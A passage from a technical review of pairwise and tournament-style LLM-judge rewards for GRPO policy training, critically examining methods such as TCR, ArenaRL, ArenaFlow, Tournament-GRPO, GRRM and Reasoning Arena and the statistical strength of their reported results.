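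The approximation doesn't always find this solution. A and B both have two wins and one loss, so the program could put either first. If it puts B first, then A, C and D still form a cycle with one win each, and the program has to choose again. One possible result is the ranking B, C, D, A, which removes two correct verdicts and keeps the wrong one. A, the best response, then ties for the lowest reward. A developer could avoid this in small groups by checking every ranking, since four responses have only 24 rankings.

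The method also imposes an order on the three essays whose cycle reflects a real trade-off. Each essay has one win and one loss, so the method chooses arbitrarily which comes first and assigns rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TCR may remove valid preferences when a cycle isn't noise.

The justification for removing verdicts assumes that errors are random and independent. A wrong verdict between two responses far apart in the ranking conflicts with many correct ones, so it tends to appear in more cycles. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the verdicts that the program removed were wrong, while only 20% of all verdicts were. But the simulations also assume independent errors, and real judges have consistent biases too, which TCR would leave in place.

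#### Results in policy training

The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter policy with GSPO, a related algorithm that also compares each response with its group. Both policies trained on 1,000 prompts from real conversations, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The pointwise judge gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and the listwise judge ranked all the responses at once. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

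| Reward | 14B, Arena-Hard | 14B, MT-Bench first turn | 14B, WritingBench | 8B, Arena-Hard | 8B, MT-Bench first turn | 8B, WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.1 | 7.31 | 7.95 | 49.2 | 6.58 | 7.65 |
| Pointwise | 48.4 | 7.93 | 8.12 | 50.2 | 7.32 | 7.86 |
| Listwise | 49.4 | 7.33 | 8.24 | 50.8 | 7.38 | 8.11 |
| Win rate | 51.6 | 7.58 | 8.44 | 51.9 | 6.89 | 8.39 |
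| Elo | 52.0 | 7.87 | 8.32 | 50.9 | 7.31 | 8.19 |
| TCR | 52.9 | 8.06 | 8.56 | 52.5 | 7.46 | 8.37 |

With the same judge model and training prompts, all three pairwise methods beat pointwise scores on Arena-Hard and WritingBench. On the first turn of MT-Bench, a test of conversation, pointwise scores beat win rates for both policies. The experiment also compared Elo with win rates, which Guo and colleagues had not done. Neither method was consistently better. Elo did better on the first turn of MT-Bench, and win rates did better on WritingBench.

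TCR has the highest score in five of the six columns. Its lead over win rates on the first turn of MT-Bench is far larger than the variation between runs. On the second turn, which the table leaves out, its leads of 0.44 points for the 14B policy and 0.13 for the 8B policy are closer to that variation. On Arena-Hard, it leads by only 1.3 points for the 14B policy, and each method has a standard deviation of about one point. But in further experiments with four judge prompts, TCR led win rates on Arena-Hard every time, by 0.8 to 1.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

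It is less clear that removing cycles produced the improvement. When a group has no cycles or ties, TCR's rewards are wins minus losses, which give the same GRPO advantages as win rates, so the two methods can differ only on groups with a cycle or a tie. If win rates give no credit for a tie, as in Pref-GRPO's formula, a tie counts as a loss for both responses, whereas TCR treats it as neutral.

Another run in the same paper helps separate these explanations. HodgeRank, an older ranking method, finds the scores whose differences best fit all the verdicts. When the judge has compared every pair, these scores equal (wins − losses) / N, with ties treated as neutral. After GRPO's rescaling, HodgeRank is therefore the same as TCR without the step that removes verdicts. HodgeRank scored 52.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 52.9 for TCR and 51.6 for win rates. TCR's 0.4-point lead over HodgeRank is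 well within the variation between runs, so this benchmark gives little evidence that removing the contradictory verdicts helped. TCR's clearest lead over win rates was on the first turn of MT-Bench, but Liu and colleagues don't report HodgeRank's results on that benchmark.

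## ArenaRL and the choice of tournament format

Pref-GRPO's win rates and TCR both require the judge to compare every pair, which takes 120 comparisons for a group of 16. In January 2026, researchers at Alibaba published *ArenaRL*, which tests whether a tournament with fewer comparisons can replace the full round robin. They trained the same policy with the same judge under five tournament formats.

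The policy is an agent, a language model that works through a task in several steps and calls tools such as a map service or web search. Its tasks are planning trips and writing research reports, which have no answer key. In this section, a response means a complete run, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer.

### Why pointwise scores bunch together

ArenaRL argues that pointwise scores become less useful as the policy improves, because its responses become similarly good and their scores end up in a narrow range. Tongyi Agent, the Alibaba group that announced the method and released its code, gives the example of a group whose scores all fall between 0.8 and 0.9. The judge's random variation doesn't shrink along with the range, so it can be larger than the real differences in quality.

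The table works through a made-up case in which repeated scores for the same response vary with a standard deviation of 0.03.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the four responses deserve | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.82, 0.84, 0.86, 0.88 |
| Share of the variance in rewards that is noise | 1% | 57% |
| Chance that two neighbours swap places | Almost zero | 32% |

GRPO's rescaling makes the updates about as large in the late case as in the early one, so it does not reduce the effect of the noise on the policy.

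Some evidence suggests that this happens. In the image-editing experiment described earlier, the spread of rewards from the pointwise judge EditScore had halved by step 300. In ArenaRL's travel experiments, GRPO with pointwise scores left the policy's average result unchanged, although other differences between the runs could also explain that.

Close responses are hard for a pairwise judge too. The argument favours comparison only if comparing two responses directly is more reliable than taking the difference between their separate scores, and the J1 results on that point were mixed.

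### How the judge scores a match

ArenaRL's judge is Qwen3-Max, a general-purpose Alibaba model. The researchers prompted it with a detailed rubric but, unlike with J1 and RRM, did not train it to judge. It reads two responses, writes short critiques of both and scores each from 0 to 10.

For travel planning, three marks cover the agent's tool calls (breadth, relevance and detail) and four cover the answer (relevance, feasibility, detail and clarity). The judge averages each set, rounds it to a whole number and combines the two:

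score = 0.6 × process + 0.4 × answer

Each match produces a score for each response as well as a winner. A response with 8 for process and 7 for its answer scores 7.6 overall, while one with 7 for process and 8 for its answer scores 7.4, because process has more weight. For research reports, the two count equally.

To reduce position bias, the judge scores each pair in both orders. Suppose A deserves 7.6 and B deserves 7.4, but the judge adds half a point to whichever response comes first. A wins 8.1 to 7.4 when it comes first and loses 7.6 to 7.9 when it comes second. Averaging each response's two scores gives A 7.85 and B 7.65, so the bonus cancels and A wins. If conflicting verdicts counted as a tie, this pair would be undecided. Averaging works only if the bonus is about the same size in both orders.

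### The five formats

A round robin compares every response with every other, which takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight. ArenaRL treats this format as the standard for formats that use fewer comparisons to match.

**Anchor-based ranking.** One response in the group comes from greedy decoding, in which the policy picks its most probable token at every step. The judge compares each of the other seven with this anchor, and the program ranks all eight by their scores. The anchor's score is its average over the seven comparisons. Writing-Zero, by contrast, draws its reference at random and records only wins and losses.

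A greedy response is a sensible anchor for comparisons because it improves with the policy and doesn't depend on sampling luck. But the policy also learns from the anchor, and GRPO's calculation assumes that every response the policy learns from is a random sample.

**Seeded single elimination** starts with the same seven comparisons and uses the scores as seeds for a knockout. The first round pairs the first seed with the eighth, the second seed with the seventh, and so on. If the seeds are accurate, the two best responses start in opposite halves of the draw. In a random draw of eight, they land in the same half 43% of the time, and the second-best then cannot reach the final.

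The knockout adds another seven comparisons, for a total of 14. Responses that reach later rounds rank higher, and those that lose in the same round rank by their total scores, including the score against the anchor.

These totals matter a lot because half the group loses in the first round. In a group of eight, the scores alone determine how the four first-round losers rank, from fifth to last. Seeding also depends on scores rather than wins. ArenaRL is meant to replace absolute scores, but much of its ranking still relies on them, although its judge scores each response alongside a second one.

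The format saves no comparisons in very small groups. With four responses, seeding takes three comparisons and the knockout takes three more, the same total as a round robin. The tournament also covers fewer distinct pairs, because it compares the anchor with at least one response twice.

In **double elimination**, a response drops out only after two defeats. Those with one defeat continue in a second bracket, so a single wrong verdict can't remove the best response. Seven of the eight responses must lose twice, and each comparison produces one defeat, so the format takes about 14 comparisons. The researchers drew this bracket at random to keep the budget equal to the seeded format's.

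In a Swiss-system tournament, no response is eliminated. In each round, the program pairs responses with the same record of wins and losses. After three rounds, a group of eight always has one response with three wins, three with two, three with one, and one with none. The program breaks ties by the Buchholz score, which is the total number of wins by a response's past opponents. A loss to the eventual winner therefore lowers a response's ranking less than a loss to a weak opponent.

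*ArenaRL* lists the Swiss system as needing N log N comparisons, which would be 24 for eight responses. Its own description, about log₂ N rounds of N/2 matches, gives only 12. *DR-Arena* (2026), a framework for evaluating research agents, describes the same design. Each of n entrants meets about log₂ n opponents, and every match counts for two entrants, so the total is half of n log₂ n. N log N is correct as a rough growth rate, but listing it beside an exact count such as the seeded knockout's 2N − 2 makes the Swiss system appear to need more comparisons, when for eight responses it needs 12 and the knockout needs 14.

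Three rounds is also the minimum for eight entrants. *DR-Arena* ranked six models and used four rounds to reduce the effect of chance in the early pairings, though three would have been enough in theory. A fourth round in ArenaRL would have brought the Swiss system to 16 comparisons, close to the seeded format's 14.

### From rank to advantage

Whatever the format, the tournament ends with a rank for each response, from 0 for the best to N − 1 for the worst. The program turns the rank into a reward:

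rᵢ = 1 − rankᵢ / (N − 1)

GRPO's usual formula then turns the rewards into advantages. The table shows them for a group of eight.

| Place | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1.53 |
| 2nd | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| 3rd | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 4th | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 5th | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| 6th | 0.29 | −0.65 |
| 7th | 0.14 | −1.09 |
| 8th | 0 | −1.53 |

Every group of eight gets these same advantages. In a group of N, the largest is √(3(N − 1)/(N + 1)), which is 1.34 for four, 1.53 for eight and 1.63 for 16. Round-robin win rates produce the same advantages when the judge is consistent and declares no ties.

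A fixed scale limits the advantage an outlier can get. Under pointwise scoring, a single outlier in a group of eight could get an advantage of up to 2.65, while the top rank always gets 1.53. But ranks, like win rates, can separate responses that are equally good. If all eight are, chance decides which gets 1.53 and which gets −1.53. Win rates can at least give equal rewards to responses that beat each other in a cycle, whereas ArenaRL always produces a strict order. Its rewards are better than bunched pointwise scores only to the extent that the judge orders close responses correctly more often than pointwise scoring does.

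The placement of seeds in the bracket also affects the advantages. The published pseudocode places odd-numbered seeds from the front of the bracket and even-numbered seeds from the back. This works well with eight responses, since the top two seeds can meet only in the final and none of the top four can meet before the second round. But with 16 responses, the first seed can meet the third in the second round, and the second can meet the fourth.

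Even with perfect seeds and a perfect judge, the third-best of 16 responses would therefore finish no higher than fifth, while the fifth- and sixth-best would reach the semi-finals. The third-best response's advantage would fall from 1.19 to at most 0.76. A conventional bracket, which keeps the top four seeds apart until the semi-finals, would avoid this without extra comparisons.

The pseudocode also has no rule for ties. If two scores are equal, the response listed second advances, which in the first round is the lower seed. Responses of similar quality are likely to tie because the judge rounds its marks before combining them. Anyone reproducing the method could let the higher seed advance instead.

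### Comparing the formats on Open-Travel

The researchers compared the tournament formats on Open-Travel, a benchmark of 250 travel requests that they built from real user queries. It has 50 requests for each of five task types: routes with several stops, searches for nearby places, comparisons of transport, one-day trips and multi-day trips. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, already fine-tuned on example runs.

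After training, two evaluators, Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet, compared each of the policy's responses with a fixed response from a strong commercial model. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the policy won, excluding ties. The table gives the mean win rate over the five tasks for groups of eight.

| Format | Number of comparisons | With N = 8 | Calls in both orders | Win rate after training |
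|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor-based | N − 1 | 7 | 14 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | (N/2) log₂ N | 12 | 24 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | About 2N − 2 | 14 | 28 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 2N − 2 | 14 | 28 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 56 | 32.9% |

All five formats improved the policy by at least 11 points, too large a gain to be due to chance in the test. ArenaRL concludes that the seeded format performs nearly as well as the round robin with half the compute, and uses it for the main experiments.

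That second conclusion is weaker. A difference of 0.4 points on 250 requests corresponds to a single request. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two policies could easily be off by 7 or 8 points in either direction. Evaluating both policies on the same requests narrows this range somewhat, but differences between training runs widen it. The results are consistent with the seeded format being as good as a round robin or several points worse. Even the seeded format's 4.7-point lead over the anchor alone could be due to chance.

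The results on individual tasks are another reason for caution. On searches for nearby places, the seeded format reached 69.9%, compared with 66.3% for the round robin, 43.0% for the Swiss system and 41.3% for the anchor. On the other four tasks, the seeded format had the lowest average, at 23.2%, compared with 24.5% for the round robin, 24.6% for the Swiss system and 24.4% for the anchor. Its lead over the Swiss system and the anchor therefore comes entirely from one task with 50 requests. A gap of more than 25 points is probably real for those particular policies, but it is weak evidence about which format works best in general.

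The comparison also confounds tournament format with seeding. Only the seeded knockout used scores against the anchor to set its starting order, while double elimination and the Swiss system started in random order. The researchers attribute the weaker results of those two formats partly to the lack of seeding. Testing a seeded Swiss tournament or an unseeded knockout would show how much the seeding contributes.

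A more direct test would rank the same groups of responses by each format and measure how closely each ranking matches the round robin's. *SEAL* (2026) does this for a different purpose, ranking models on benchmarks where their results have become too similar to separate. An unseeded bracket's Spearman correlation with full pairwise judging, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.93 on two benchmarks, 0.83 on a third and 0.57 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Pointwise scores correlated better than the bracket on three of the four.

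*SEAL* ranks models across many tasks, which lets errors cancel. A ranking of responses to a single prompt lacks this averaging, so an unseeded bracket would probably do worse there. *SEAL* seeds its bracket with less compute than ArenaRL by having a judge read the candidates as a list and sort them into rough tiers. If seeding took one call, a group of eight would need about eight calls instead of 14, with each pair judged in a single order.

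Group size mattered more than tournament format. Under the seeded knockout, the policy reached 20.8% with groups of two, 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16. Larger groups also give the policy more responses to learn from at each step, so this gain required extra compute to generate them.

### The main results and what else differed

For their main comparison, the researchers trained the same fine-tuned model with GRPO and GSPO, which both used pointwise scores, and with ArenaRL. They tested the resulting models on Open-Travel, Open-DeepResearch (100 requests for research reports), and three public writing benchmarks.

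| Training | Open-Travel | Open-DeepResearch | Valid research reports | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO, pointwise scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| GSPO, pointwise scores | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

The research win rates count only the requests for which the agent produced a valid report. The other policies often ran out of context before finishing, so GRPO's 25.2% covers only 17 requests. If a missing report counted as a loss, GRPO would win about 4% of the time and ArenaRL about 64%. Much of ArenaRL's advantage on this benchmark therefore comes from finishing the task, which is a real improvement for users but is different from telling two good reports apart.

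The pointwise runs used the same judge model and rubrics as ArenaRL, but their judge graded only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also graded the tool calls. The evaluators graded both, and on Open-Travel the process counts for 60% of the score, so the pointwise policies received no direct reward for most of what that test measured.

The evaluation was also pairwise, like ArenaRL's training, and Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two evaluators, with the same judging prompts. A policy that had learned Qwen3-Max's preferences would score higher on this test even if its plans were no better. ArenaRL reports that the model evaluators agreed with human evaluators 73.9% of the time, which makes such a gain less likely but doesn't rule it out. The writing benchmarks are further evidence against it, because there a model scored text quality instead of comparing outputs in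 pairs, and ArenaRL still led GRPO by 6.7 points.

Tongyi Agent also reports results from Amap, Alibaba's map service, where ArenaRL raised the "core business metric" for open-ended planning from 69% to 80%. It does not define that metric or compare ArenaRL with another reward, so the figure shows only that the method works outside the benchmarks.

### ArenaFlow and a fairer comparison

*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extended ArenaRL's seeded knockout. Its experiments include two pairwise methods whose judge read only the final answers, so the effect of comparing answers can be separated from the effect of showing the judge the process. The policy again had 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-Max was the judge throughout. The last column gives scores on DeepResearch Bench, 100 expert research tasks that none of these policies had been trained on.

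| Method | What the judge read | Open-Travel | Open-DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, pointwise scores | Answer | 16.4% | 25.2% | 28.6 |
| Writing-Zero (random reference) | Answer | 25.8% | 40.1% | – |
| Pref-GRPO (round robin) | Answer | 32.2% | 47.3% | 34.1 |
| ArenaRL (seeded knockout) | Answer and process | 35.9% | 54.7% | 37.6 |
| ArenaFlow | Answer and process | 55.4% | 69.1% | 43.2 |

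Pref-GRPO beat pointwise GRPO by 15.8 points on Open-Travel, although both judges read only the answer. Comparison therefore explains a large part of ArenaRL's success, and a judge doesn't need to read the process to produce a big gain. However, Pref-GRPO also used 120 judge calls for a group of 16 responses, while GRPO used 16. A pointwise judge that averaged seven scores per response would have needed nearly as many calls as Pref-GRPO, but neither paper tests one.

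The round robin beat a random reference by 6.4 points, similar to its 5.1-point lead over the anchor in ArenaRL's test of formats. The two experiments used different kinds of reference, and both suggest that comparing every response with a single one gives worse results than a round robin.

ArenaRL's lead over Pref-GRPO is harder to interpret because ArenaRL's judge read the process but made only a quarter as many comparisons, and its policy skipped the fine-tuning on example runs that the first three methods had. That is why its results here are lower than the 41.8% and 64.3% in its own paper. On DeepResearch Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the reports' content and readability against a reference, without grading the process. The methods finished in the same order, with smaller gaps, which provides some reassurance about the evaluation.

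For eight groups of 16, Zhang and colleagues count 128 judge calls for GRPO, 960 for Pref-GRPO and 240 for ArenaRL. The pairwise counts are for judging each pair in one order. ArenaRL's judge would need 480 calls to score every pair in both orders, as its description requires. Its calls are also longer, at about 6,300 tokens each compared with 4,000 for Pref-GRPO, because the judge reads both agents' tool calls, so ArenaRL reduces the number of tokens by less than the number of calls.

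#### Rewarding individual steps

ArenaRL gives every step of a response the same advantage, so a useful search and a pointless one in a winning run get equal credit. ArenaFlow asks the judge to name the steps that decided each match, and it raises their advantage:

advantage of step k = Aᵢ + max(Aᵢ, 0) × gᵢₖ

Here Aᵢ is the response's advantage from the tournament, and gᵢₖ runs from 0 for a step the judge never named to nearly 1 for the most important step in the run. Steps named in later rounds count for more because they helped beat stronger opponents. In a group of 16, the winner's unnamed steps have an advantage of 1.63 and its most important step has about 3.25. Responses in the bottom half get no adjustment, so the advantages in a group no longer sum to zero.

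The judge also writes a short description of a reusable strategy, which ArenaFlow stores in a memory. For each new request, ArenaFlow finds three relevant strategies and adds them to the policy's prompt. It tracks which ones the judge credits with wins and drops those that don't help.

Removing the extra credit for steps lowered the Open-Travel result from 55.4% to 48.6%, while removing the memory lowered it to 41.2%. The memory is therefore the most important addition, but it works by adding advice to the policy's prompt, not by improving how verdicts are converted to rewards. Without the memory, ArenaFlow leads ArenaRL by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance on a test of this size.

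When Zhang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-Max with GPT-5 as ArenaRL's training judge, ArenaFlow reached 56.8%, slightly more than before, although GPT-5 was not one of the evaluators. The gains in this setup evidently don't depend on using the same model as judge and evaluator.

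## Tournament-GRPO and Reasoning Arena, which judge only some of the pairs

ArenaRL's seeded knockout halves the comparisons for a group of eight, but it ranks the early losers by their scores. Two later systems leave out pairs in other ways. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs several knockouts on the same group and adds up each response's wins. As soon as a response is finished, *Reasoning Arena* compares it with a few others, then estimates the responses' strengths from the results.

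### How Tournament-GRPO assigns rewards

The program shuffles the N responses to a prompt and divides them into small sets. The judge reads one set at a time, along with criteria written for that prompt, and picks a fixed number of winners. Each winner gets a point and advances to the next round, where the program shuffles the remaining responses into new sets. The tournament stops when few enough responses are left. The program then reshuffles all N responses and runs another tournament. After M tournaments, it adds up each response's points.

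Yang and colleagues tested two tournament designs with groups of eight responses. In the first, the judge picks one winner from each pair, so a tournament is an ordinary knockout that takes seven calls. In the second, the judge picks two winners from each set of four. This takes two calls in the first round and one in the second, and the tournament stops with two responses left.

The reward comes from the total points sᵢ:

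rᵢ = (sᵢ − lowest total) / (highest total − lowest total)

A response also gets 1 for following the required format. If every response follows it, GRPO computes the same advantages from these rewards as from the unscaled points.

Even when averaged over many draws, a knockout gives different advantages from a round robin. In the earlier knockout among four responses, the draw decided whether B or C won a match. Averaged over all possible draws, A, B, C and D get 2, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 points, which give advantages of 1.65, −0.11, −0.55 and −0.99. Round-robin win rates would give B an advantage of 0.45. Repeated knockouts therefore favour the best response more strongly than a round robin does, and slightly discourage the second-best.

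Sets of four have a different limitation. With eight responses and a consistent judge, the best two always advance together and finish with equal points, and the worst two never score, so running more tournaments can't rank the responses within either pair.

### Results on research reports

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searched the web and wrote long answers to research questions. Unlike J1 and RRM, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, named winners without writing reasoning. Yang and colleagues compared pairwise knockout tournaments with a full round robin and with five methods based on pointwise scores. They tested the policies on DeepResearch Bench, with first the training judge and then Qwen3-30B as evaluator, and on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark.

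| Reward | Judge calls | Training hours | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 1, other evaluator | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, average of five methods | 8 or more | 11.48 | 38.98 | 39.79 | 29.27 | 49.69 |
| Round robin | 28 | 88.59 | 46.25 | 50.57 | 35.50 | 51.69 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 59.65 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 38.64 | 51.30 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 62.91 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 42.02 | 52.54 |
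| 3 tournaments | 21 | 67.77 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 38.71 | 51.56 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73.05 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 43.06 | 51.05 |

Judge calls are counted per prompt, and training hours cover the first epoch (one pass through the training data). After that epoch, three tournaments scored 6.03 points higher than the round robin, with 25% fewer judge calls and 23.5% less training time.

The time saving has little to do with the number of calls. Four tournaments use 28 calls, as many as the round robin, yet training took 15.5 hours less. Reducing the calls from 28 to 21 saved only another 5.3 hours. A single tournament took five times as long as pointwise training, which uses about as many calls, so something other than the calls must take up most of the time, perhaps longer responses or more web searches.

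The five pointwise methods also differ widely in quality and in the number of judge calls they need, which their average doesn't show. Three of them judge each criterion separately, which takes 40 to 56 calls for eight responses with five to seven criteria. One of these three, GDPO, which normalizes different kinds of reward separately, reached 50.71 after the second epoch, about the same as the round robin.

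### Why fewer comparisons could score higher

A knockout uses fewer comparisons than a round robin. It also concentrates the rewards on the best response, which might help the policy learn faster. The 21-call version compares pairs, as the round robin does, so the gain can't come from the judge reading more responses at once. Its calls present 42 responses, compared with 56 for the round robin. Only the tournaments that use sets of four put more text in each call. Eight of them take 24 calls but present 96 responses.

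Chance is at least as plausible an explanation for the 6-point lead. After the second epoch, the policy trained with three tournaments had fallen 2.8 points behind the one trained with the round robin, while the policy trained with four tournaments had risen from 46.33 to 55.04. With sets of four, three tournaments gave the worst result after that epoch and eight gave the best. No obvious property of the reward explains this pattern.

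Each result comes from a single training run, and the 6-point lead comes from the best of ten tournament settings. On average, the ten settings led the round robin by only 0.9 points after the first epoch and 1.2 after the second. Yang and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times and the scores barely changed, but this measures how consistent the evaluator is, not how much results would vary between training runs.

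The strongest evidence for the tournaments is that all four settings in the table scored 3 to 8 points above the round robin under the other evaluator. However, all four comparisons use the same round-robin run, so one unlucky run could explain the whole pattern. On HealthBench, the four settings average 51.6, almost exactly the round robin's score. Pairwise comparison beats most of the pointwise methods here, and a few knockouts seem able to replace a full round robin, but the results don't show that leaving out pairs improves the reward.

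### Ranking the whole group in one call

A judge that can pick two winners from four responses might also rank all four. The *GRRM* paper, by a different team, Yang and colleagues, trains a judge to do this for machine translation. The judge reads the source text and up to four translations, compares them in writing, ranks them and gives each a score. GRPO uses the scores as rewards, so a group of four takes one judge call instead of the six needed to compare every pair.

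The judge's own training reward has two parts. The first is the share of pairs it orders correctly, where a tie counts as correct only if the labels are also tied. The second compares the gaps between scores with the gaps between labels, and is 1 for an exact match, 0.6 for an error of one point, 0.2 for two points and 0 for anything larger. For example, if two translations have labels of 9 and 7 and the judge scores them 8 and 5, the gap is one point too wide and the second part is 0.6. The whole reward is 0 if the judge's written ranking contradicts its scores. Unlike a reward for correct verdicts, this reward also trains the judge on how far apart the responses should be.

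GRRM ordered 64.4% of pairs correctly on average across benchmarks with human translations or ratings, compared with 62.1% for a scalar reward model built on the same language model and 48.6% for a pointwise reasoning judge. Its lead was much larger on a set of idioms, slang and specialist terms, where it reached 73.9%, compared with 58.8% for the scalar model and 38.4% for the pointwise judge. This harder test had only two translations per source, so it shows the benefit of comparing translations but not of reading four together.

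The training labels put the pointwise judge at a disadvantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced GRRM's labels by comparing translations, but produced the pointwise judge's labels by scoring each translation separately. Gemini was right on 70.1% of pairs when it compared translations and 56.2% when it scored them separately, so part of GRRM's lead may come from better labels.

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter translation policy with groups of four. The table shows scores from another language model that compared the results with human translations. BLEURT is an automatic metric that also makes this comparison.

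| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| Scalar reward model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Pointwise judge | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

With pointwise rewards, the policy learned to answer in English even when the prompt asked for another language. The scalar model caused the same problem to a lesser extent. GRRM avoided it, although its training data was also limited to Chinese and English. GRRM's advantage over scalar rewards depends on the starting policy. When that policy translated without reasoning first, the scalar model did almost as well as GRRM (78.2 against 78.9 on the seven languages), while the pointwise judge still failed.

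These experiments don't test a reasoning judge that compares translations in pairs, so they can't show whether judging four translations in one call works as well as making six separate comparisons. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, ranking all the responses at once with a general-purpose judge did worse on Arena-Hard and WritingBench than using win rates. It may be necessary to train a judge specifically to rank groups, as GRRM does.

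A single ranking can't contain a cycle, but it can still depend on the order in which the responses appear, and one call can't show whether it does. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) measures the stability of rewards for reasoning about images. Its judge ranks the responses with correct answers in one call. Over four repeats on 500 prompts, the average variance of a reward was 0.016, compared with 0.026 for pointwise scores. The lower variance may mean that the rewards are more stable, or only that they are less spread out, in which case GRPO would magnify the noise again when it rescales them.

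Group size is another constraint. The GRRM paper warns that accuracy may fall for groups much larger than those in training. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) uses a classifier to predict the order of a list without written reasoning. If every possible order is a separate class, four responses need 24 classes and eight need 40,320.

### Which groups Reasoning Arena judges

*Reasoning Arena* trains a policy on mathematics and science problems whose answers a program can check. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. If all eight responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. The usual remedy is to discard the group and generate another, which wastes the computation spent on the first. Reasoning Arena keeps the correctness rewards for mixed groups and sends only the uniform groups to a pairwise judge.

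The judge is also given the correct answer, and it can declare a tie. In one group where every answer was right, it preferred a response that justified a step over one that skipped it. GRPO then gives the less rigorous responses negative advantages, even though their answers are correct.

Groups with only wrong answers are riskier. In an example from the paper, the correct answer to a counting problem is 27. One response guesses 41, and another gets 20 by assuming a simple pattern that doesn't hold. The judge chose the second, partly because 20 is closer to 27, but closeness means little in a counting problem. The second response at least attempts a derivation, but rewarding it could also teach the policy to generalize without justification.

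### How it picks opponents

The judge compares each new response with up to three finished ones: the current best, median and worst by win rate. The second response to finish has one opponent, the third has two, and each later one has three. A group of eight therefore takes at most 1 + 2 + 3 × 5 = 18 comparisons. A group of N takes at most 3N − 6, so 16 responses take at most 42 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to judge every pair.

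This schedule gives the responses different opponents. The current best meets every new response, including weak ones, while a response that finishes late might meet only three opponents. A win rate counts a win over the worst response as much as a win over the best.

Using only three opponents also limits how precisely the program can place a new response. If the judge is consistent, the results show only whether the response belongs above the best, between the best and the median, between the median and the worst, or below the worst. The judge may never compare two late responses in the same range, and no calculation can then show which one it would have preferred.

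### Fitting strengths to incomplete results

Reasoning Arena turns the results into rewards by fitting a Bradley-Terry model. It chooses a strength βᵢ for each response so that the observed results are likely, while a penalty keeps the strengths close to zero. If every verdict counts as a definite win, the fit minimizes

−2 × Σ log P(winner beats loser) + ½ × Σ βᵢ²

The first sum runs over all comparisons and the second over all responses. The factor of 2 appears because the program enters each result twice, once from each side. *Reasoning Arena* describes this as a correction for position bias, but the second entry repeats the same verdict and adds no information. The program also presents the two responses in random order, which turns a constant bias into noise.

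With only four responses, the live schedule would cover all six pairs. To see how the fit handles missing results, suppose instead that the judge never compares A with C or B with D, and that its other four verdicts agree with the ranking A, B, C, D.

| Response | Results | Win rate | Advantage | Fitted strength | Scaled to 0–1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beat B and D | 1 | 1.41 | 0.92 | 1 | 1.39 |
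| B | Beat C, lost to A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| C | Beat D, lost to B | 0.5 | 0 | −0.18 | 0.40 | −0.27 |
| D | Lost to A and C | 0 | −1.41 | −0.92 | 0 | −1.39 |

B and C have the same win rate, but B beat C and faced stronger opponents, so the fit ranks B higher.

#### Why the fit adds little to a complete round robin

Without the penalty, the fitted strengths make each response's expected number of wins equal its actual number (Butler and Whelan, 2000, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*). The expected number is the sum of the response's win probabilities over its comparisons.

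In a complete round robin, this means strengths and win counts rank the responses in the same order. If B is stronger than C, it has a better chance than C against every other response, and a better than even chance against C. B therefore has more expected wins than C, so it must also have more actual wins.

The penalty doesn't change this order, because the term it adds also grows with strength, so that 2 × (wins − expected wins) = βᵢ. When all six verdicts are consistent, the penalized fit gives advantages of 1.35, 0.43, −0.43 and −1.35, almost the same as the 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 from win rates.

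According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), balanced tournaments are normally ranked by counting wins, and the Bradley-Terry model extends the same principle to unequal schedules. Reasoning Arena likewise uses win rates in its round-robin version and fits Bradley-Terry strengths only in its live version.

#### Unbeaten responses and the penalty

The penalty is essential because A won both its comparisons. Any finite strength gives A less than a 100% chance of winning each one, so its expected wins stay below 2. Without the penalty, raising A's strength would always improve the fit, so its strength would grow without limit. D's strength would fall without limit for the same reason.

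B and C have the same problem even though each has a win and a loss. Butler and Whelan cite a 1957 condition that finite strengths exist only if, however the competitors are divided into two groups, each group has won at least one match against the other. Here, A and B won every comparison with C and D, so the gap between B and C also grows without limit. A judge that never contradicts itself always produces such a one-sided split.

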